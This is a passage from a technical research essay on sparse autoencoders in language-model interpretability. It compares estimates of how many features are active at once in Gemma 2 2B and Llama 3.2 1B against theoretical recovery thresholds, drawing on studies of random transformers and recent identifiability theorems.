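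Jin and colleagues measured how concentrated an activation is in its coordinates, without using a dictionary of features, so their result does not directly show that k is lower on unfamiliar text. Their main measure is the share of an activation's squared length in its largest coordinates, for example the top 10%. They also used Hoyer sparsity, which is a rescaled soft count of the d coordinates.

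Suppose that a single feature is active in a four-dimensional space and points equally along all four coordinates. The largest coordinate then has only 25% of the squared length, so the activation is as dense as possible by this measure. Rotating the space so that the feature lies along one coordinate raises the share to 100%, but k, the number of active features, is 1 in both cases. The finding may still reflect something real about how models handle unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show whether fewer features are active.

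SAE latents may also fail to fire on unfamiliar text. Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose descriptions named a topic or meaning. These latents failed to fire on the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in an English paraphrase. Either the model represents Serbian text differently, or the SAE detects the same features less reliably in Serbian, in which case a lower count would be an SAE error.

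### SAEs on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They chose the same L0 for both by setting K to 32 in their main experiments. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained models'. Automated interpretability scores were often similar too, especially for the larger models. If L0 described something that a model had learned, we might expect SAEs to work much worse on the random models.

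Part of the explanation may be that text consists of a limited set of tokens. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the SAEs for the largest model had 262,144 latents, enough for at least one per token, even if the token's vector is random and isn't built from smaller parts. In line with this, latents from the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. When Heap and colleagues instead gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, reconstruction was often far worse.

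Random networks may also make their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues compared synthetic data made from sparse features to Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. SAEs could initially reconstruct the synthetic data with much sparser codes than the noise, but the difference was slight after both had passed through a small random network. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that training Pythia-70M did not make its hidden states more predictable than they were before training.

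Even an untrained transformer, which has learned nothing, could have a large L0 in the sense of the sparse model. Suppose its activation at one token is that token's vector plus the average of the vectors for 1,000 different earlier tokens. If each token's vector counts as a feature, 1,001 features are active. The soft count is only about 4, because each earlier token contributes a thousandth as much as the current one.

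A good reconstruction at L0 = 32 is therefore weak evidence that a trained model uses about 32 learned features at a time, because the sparsity could come from the text or the architecture. Methods for estimating k also need to be tested on randomized models. For example, if the bend in decoder pairwise cosine similarity also appeared near an L0 of 200 in a randomized copy of Gemma 2 2B, it would be hard to attribute the bend to features Gemma had learned.

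In the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Latents from the random models showed no such trend, so the control doesn't show that SAEs miss what trained models learn. A count restricted to latents that respond to more than a few specific tokens might be more informative about the trained model than L0, but it would also exclude learned features that represent single words.

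## Whether the estimates fall within the thresholds

The most direct estimate of k, the number of active features, is about 200, based on the angles between SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Trainers typically choose an L0 of 50 to 100 for released SAEs. The table compares both numbers with the main thresholds.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| d | 2,304 | 2,048 |
| √d | 48 | 45 |
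| d^(2/3) | 174 | 161 |
| Typical released L0 | 50–100 | 50–100 |
| Released L0 divided by √d | 1.0–2.1 | 1.1–2.2 |
| Released L0 as a share of d | 2–4% | 2–5% |
| Inferred k | about 200 | about 200 |
| Inferred k divided by √d | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Inferred k divided by d^(2/3) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Inferred k as a share of d | 9% | 10% |

Even an L0 of 50 is slightly above √d in both models. The inferred value is more than four times √d and slightly above d^(2/3), but only about a tenth of d.

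The real gap is probably wider. Most square-root theorems divide √d by a logarithm, which lowers the limit for Gemma to about 6. The d^(2/3) limit of Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan is lower for large dictionaries. With 32,768 features, the width of the SAEs behind the estimate, it would shrink by a factor of at least 54, from 174 to about 3 or less.

The estimate of 200 may also be too low, because the SAEs probably have too few latents for all of the model's features. Most of the proofs require strengths that are symmetric around zero. Subtracting pairs of activations makes the strengths symmetric but roughly doubles k, so the number to compare with √d = 48 would be about 400.

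### Growth with model size

The thresholds describe how the permitted k grows with d, but a ratio at one size doesn't show how k grows. A k of 200 at d = 2,304 fits k = 4.2√d, k = 0.087d, and a constant k of 200 in every model. At d = 16,384, these rules give 533, 1,422 and 200.

Comparing Gemma with Llama doesn't help much, because their dimensions differ by only 11%. If k were 200 in Gemma, it would be 189 in Llama under the square-root rule and 178 under the linear rule. The method can't detect a difference that small, since changing the type of SAE alone shifts the estimate by more.

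A better test would use one family of models trained on the same text, such as Pythia. There, d grows from 512 in the 70-million-parameter model to 4,096 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Over that range, k would grow 2.8-fold if it were proportional to √d, 4-fold if proportional to d^(2/3), and 8-fold if proportional to d. With an error of 25% in each estimate, we could tell 2.8 from 8, but probably not 2.8 from 4. Researchers would also need to train SAEs of several widths on each model, to check that the estimate levels off as the SAE gets wider. Using a single width could hide growth in k, because larger models probably have more features for the SAE to miss.

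Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Gao and colleagues compared language models of different sizes but held K at 32, and the Gemma Scope 2 team used the same L0 targets for every model. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls for a larger study across model sizes, but to measure how consistent SAEs are between training runs rather than to study k.

Even with good data, comparing k with the near-linear regime would be awkward, because Novikov and White's limit of roughly d/(log d)⁶ grows only like d^0.22 near d = 2,304. It doesn't grow faster than √d until d exceeds about 160,000. If k grew like √d across real models, it would therefore grow faster than the "near-linear" limit at those models' sizes.

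### Theorems about SAEs

The classical theorems are about algorithms that interpretability researchers rarely use, but three recent theorems are about SAEs. The table gives the largest k that each of these three would allow in Gemma with 32,768 features.

| Theorem from | What it guarantees | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | the SAE with the lowest error has the true features | 1, in effect |
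| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | training finds every feature | a constant, far below 181 |
| *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* | two training runs nearly agree | no explicit limit; about 198 if directions are random |

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyzes a simple SAE that has no biases and whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. S is the probability that a given feature is off. As S approaches 1, almost no activation has more than one active feature, so there is no interference and the SAE with the lowest error recovers every feature and its strength.

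Recovery can fail with only two active features. In one of the paper's examples, two features point in opposite directions and have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. They mostly cancel, and the SAE returns 0.2 for one and zero for the other. The SAE can't distinguish this case from a single feature with strength 0.2, because both produce exactly the same activation.

If 200 of 32,768 features are active on average, each one is off 99.4% of the time, which is far from the limit in the theorem. For 95% of the nonempty activations to have only one active feature, each feature would have to be off about 99.9997% of the time.

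The theorem also assumes that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. At most 2d directions can satisfy this, which is 4,608 in Gemma, so the theorem can't cover a dictionary of 32,768 features, however sparse they are. The paper's synthetic test also breaks this assumption, with 200 features in 20 dimensions. In that test, the latents responded to fewer and fewer features as S increased, so recovery seems to get worse gradually rather than fail as soon as k exceeds 1.

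*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* gives a guarantee for training, not just for the best possible SAE. Its algorithm, *bias adaptation*, adjusts each latent's bias so that the latent fires at a chosen frequency. The proof covers a simplified version with fixed biases, in which the latents learn independently. It assumes that feature directions are random, that the number of active features stays constant as the dictionary grows, and that feature strengths are positive, which suits SAEs better than random signs do.

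The theorem also limits how often features occur together. Among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be far below 1/√m, which is 0.55% for 32,768 features. If all features were equally common and each activation contained 200 of them at random, the average share would be 0.61%, which is too high. Even in this best case, k must be far below √m = 181 to satisfy the condition.

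A larger dictionary would relax this limit on k, since √m is 1,000 for a million features, but it would make the condition on individual pairs stricter. "Noun" is presumably active almost every time "country" is, so no dictionary that contains both could satisfy the condition, whatever k is. In the paper's simulations, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√m, so the condition matters beyond the proof, at least for this algorithm.

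The required number of latents is even more restrictive. If all active features are equally strong, the theorem requires roughly m^((k+3)/2) latents. For 32,768 features, that is about 35 trillion at k = 3 and 10^458 at k = 200. The proof requires so many because it relies on some latent starting close to each feature by chance. In practice, latents don't learn independently, because once one has learned a feature, there is little benefit in others learning it too. Simulations with k = 3 and k = 7 used at most three latents per feature.

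Features that are sometimes very strong also need far fewer latents, because the exponent depends on a feature's share of the activation when it is strong. A long tail of weak features would be the hardest case for this theorem, and the reconstruction curves for GPT-4 seem to suggest such a tail.

### Stable dictionaries

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* uses a weaker criterion. Its theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs trained separately on the same data have nearly the same dictionary and activate nearly the same latents, but it doesn't mention true features. Agreement is necessary for both SAEs to be correct but not sufficient, because two SAEs with too low an L0 could agree if the training objective pushes both toward the same mixtures.

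The main condition is a weaker form of the restricted isometry property. The dictionary must nearly preserve lengths only for the combined set of latents active on any two real activations. Researchers can therefore estimate it from samples, whereas checking every possible combination of latents would be infeasible.

The theorem sets no explicit limit on k, but more active latents make its condition harder to satisfy. A standard formula for random matrices implies that random directions would typically satisfy the condition until k reaches about 8.6% of d. This threshold is 198 for Gemma and 176 for Llama, so the estimate of 200 is close to it. Directions that an SAE has learned may stop satisfying the condition at a smaller k.

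The paper measures this conditioning on Pythia-160M (d = 768), using SAEs with 4,096 latents and K = 40, which is above √d ≈ 28. The measure is zero for perpendicular directions and would be about 0.10 for random ones. A standard TopK SAE scored 0.183, and a training penalty lowered this to 0.114. An SAE can therefore learn directions almost as well spread as random ones, at least among latents that are active together.

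The penalty was one of three changes to the SAE. The second lets latents have negative strengths, so one latent can replace two that point in opposite directions. The third is an encoder that refines its code over five steps. The table shows how much the sets of active latents overlapped between training runs, where 1 means they were identical. The synthetic data had the same d, with 4,096 random feature directions and 40 active features.

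| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| With the conditioning penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| With the multistep encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.38 |

The full set of changes made the runs almost identical on synthetic data, but on Pythia the same SAE had the least agreement between runs, despite having the best reconstruction. The penalty also lowered agreement on Pythia, although it helped when a separate search algorithm, rather than the encoder, chose the latents.

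None of these SAEs comes close to meeting all of the theorem's conditions on Pythia, because the theorem also requires a very small reconstruction error on almost every activation. Together, its conditions imply an error of at most 1/(24√k) of the activation's length, which is 0.7% at k = 40 and 0.3% at k = 200. The actual errors were around 40%.

While formalizing the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, the researchers found that one assumption was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

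Other conditions for uniqueness have the same weakness. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a result that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and no reconstruction error has a unique dictionary. The result could hold up to k = 1,152 in Gemma, far above the estimated number of active features, but no SAE for a language model has zero reconstruction error.

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that a trained SAE satisfies a condition of the form k < c/μ, where μ is the largest cosine between two of its directions and c is a constant. But k here is the number of latents the SAE uses, which depends on how it was trained, and whether the condition holds also depends on c. Among 32,768 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the largest cosine would be about 0.125, so c would have to be at least 25 to allow k = 200. Bhalla and colleagues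 use a similar condition with an explicit constant, μ < 1/(2k − 1), in their theorem on how SAEs capture curved shapes. With a largest cosine of 0.125, that condition would allow at most four latents per shape.

### What follows from exceeding √d

Below √d, the number of samples required in theory is fairly close to the number used in practice. With 32,768 features and k = 6, the formula of Arora, Ge and Moitra gives about 320 million samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 500 million tokens for each SAE in their main comparison of L0 values. So if Gemma had only six active features, a provably correct algorithm might work on a dataset of ordinary size, provided the unstated constants are small and the other assumptions hold. At k = 200 the proof no longer applies, because the algorithm can't identify which activations share a feature.

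But these thresholds are sufficient conditions, so exceeding one doesn't show that recovery is impossible. Shi and colleagues make this point about proofs based on coherence, whose limits don't apply to every recovery method. Spielman and colleagues do prove failure, but only for their own linear program. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also cite a result with a higher limit, which says a dictionary can be *locally* identifiable for k up to the order of 1/μ². That means no similar dictionary fits better, though a very different one might. This limit is close to d when μ is near 1/√d, and about 64 when μ = 0.125.

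SAEs recover features above √d in synthetic tests, but it isn't clear whether those tests are harder or easier than Gemma. In the most crowded version of *SynthSAEBench*, 34 features are active in 256 dimensions. That is 2.1 times √d, well below Gemma's 4.2, but 13% of d, above Gemma's 9%. The toy model with 11 active features in 40 dimensions is similarly ambiguous, at 1.7 times √d and 28% of d. These tests are harder than Gemma in this respect if difficulty depends on k/d, but easier if it depends on k/√d, in which case nobody has tested SAEs in the relevant range. An experiment with 200 active features among 32,768 in 2,304 dimensions would help settle this, and it wouldn't require a language model.

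The comparison between synthetic data and Pythia-160M is the best evidence that √d isn't the main obstacle in practice. Both had the same d, the same number of latents and the same K, which was above √d. Yet the SAE with all three changes was almost perfectly consistent on the synthetic data and the least consistent on Pythia. The difference must come from something else, such as correlated features, uneven strengths, activations that don't fit the sparse model, or the choice of K, which was exactly right for the synthetic data but may have been wrong for Pythia.

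The near-linear theorems seem suited to Gemma's k, which is 9% of d, but they require far too much data. Novikov and White's general figure of d⁴ samples is about 3 × 10^13 for Gemma, or 56,000 times the 500 million tokens that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used.

That figure is for k close to d, so it may be unfair to apply it at k = 200. The theorem's more detailed formula, with 32,768 features and every constant set to 1, gives about 4 × 10^12 samples, still 8,000 times too many. Almost all of the excess comes from a factor of (log d)⁵, which is about 28,000. Without it, the formula gives 140 million samples, fewer than the SAEs had. Subtracting pairs of activations to make the strengths symmetric would double k and raise this to 2.2 billion, which is still feasible. So the proof needs trillions of activations, but I wouldn't conclude that SPORADIC does in practice.

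More data alone wouldn't make the theorem apply, because two of its error terms don't depend on the number of samples, and their sum has to be below a small constant. With 32,768 features in Gemma, one of these terms is about 2 for any k, and the other is about 22 times k. Both are too large even at k = 1. The bound on the probability of failure, by contrast, is useful only when many features are active. With 500 million samples, k would have to be at least about 1,160. No value of k satisfies every condition with this many features, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 200 over one of 50 or 500.

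The classical theorems also assume that features combine at random, or nearly so, and that their strengths are symmetric around zero. Neither assumption seems true of language. Most of the theorems treat the samples as independent, but tokens from the same document share a topic and often much of the same text, so 500 million tokens provide less information than 500 million independent samples.

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's histogram test might still be useful at k = 200. It tests a single candidate direction and tolerates far more active features than their full algorithm. Researchers could apply it to the latents of a trained SAE, regardless of how the SAE found them. A feature that is either absent or clearly present should pass, because its inner products with the activations would form separate clusters. The test couldn't confirm a feature whose strength varies continuously down to zero,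 because no gap would divide its inner products into clusters.
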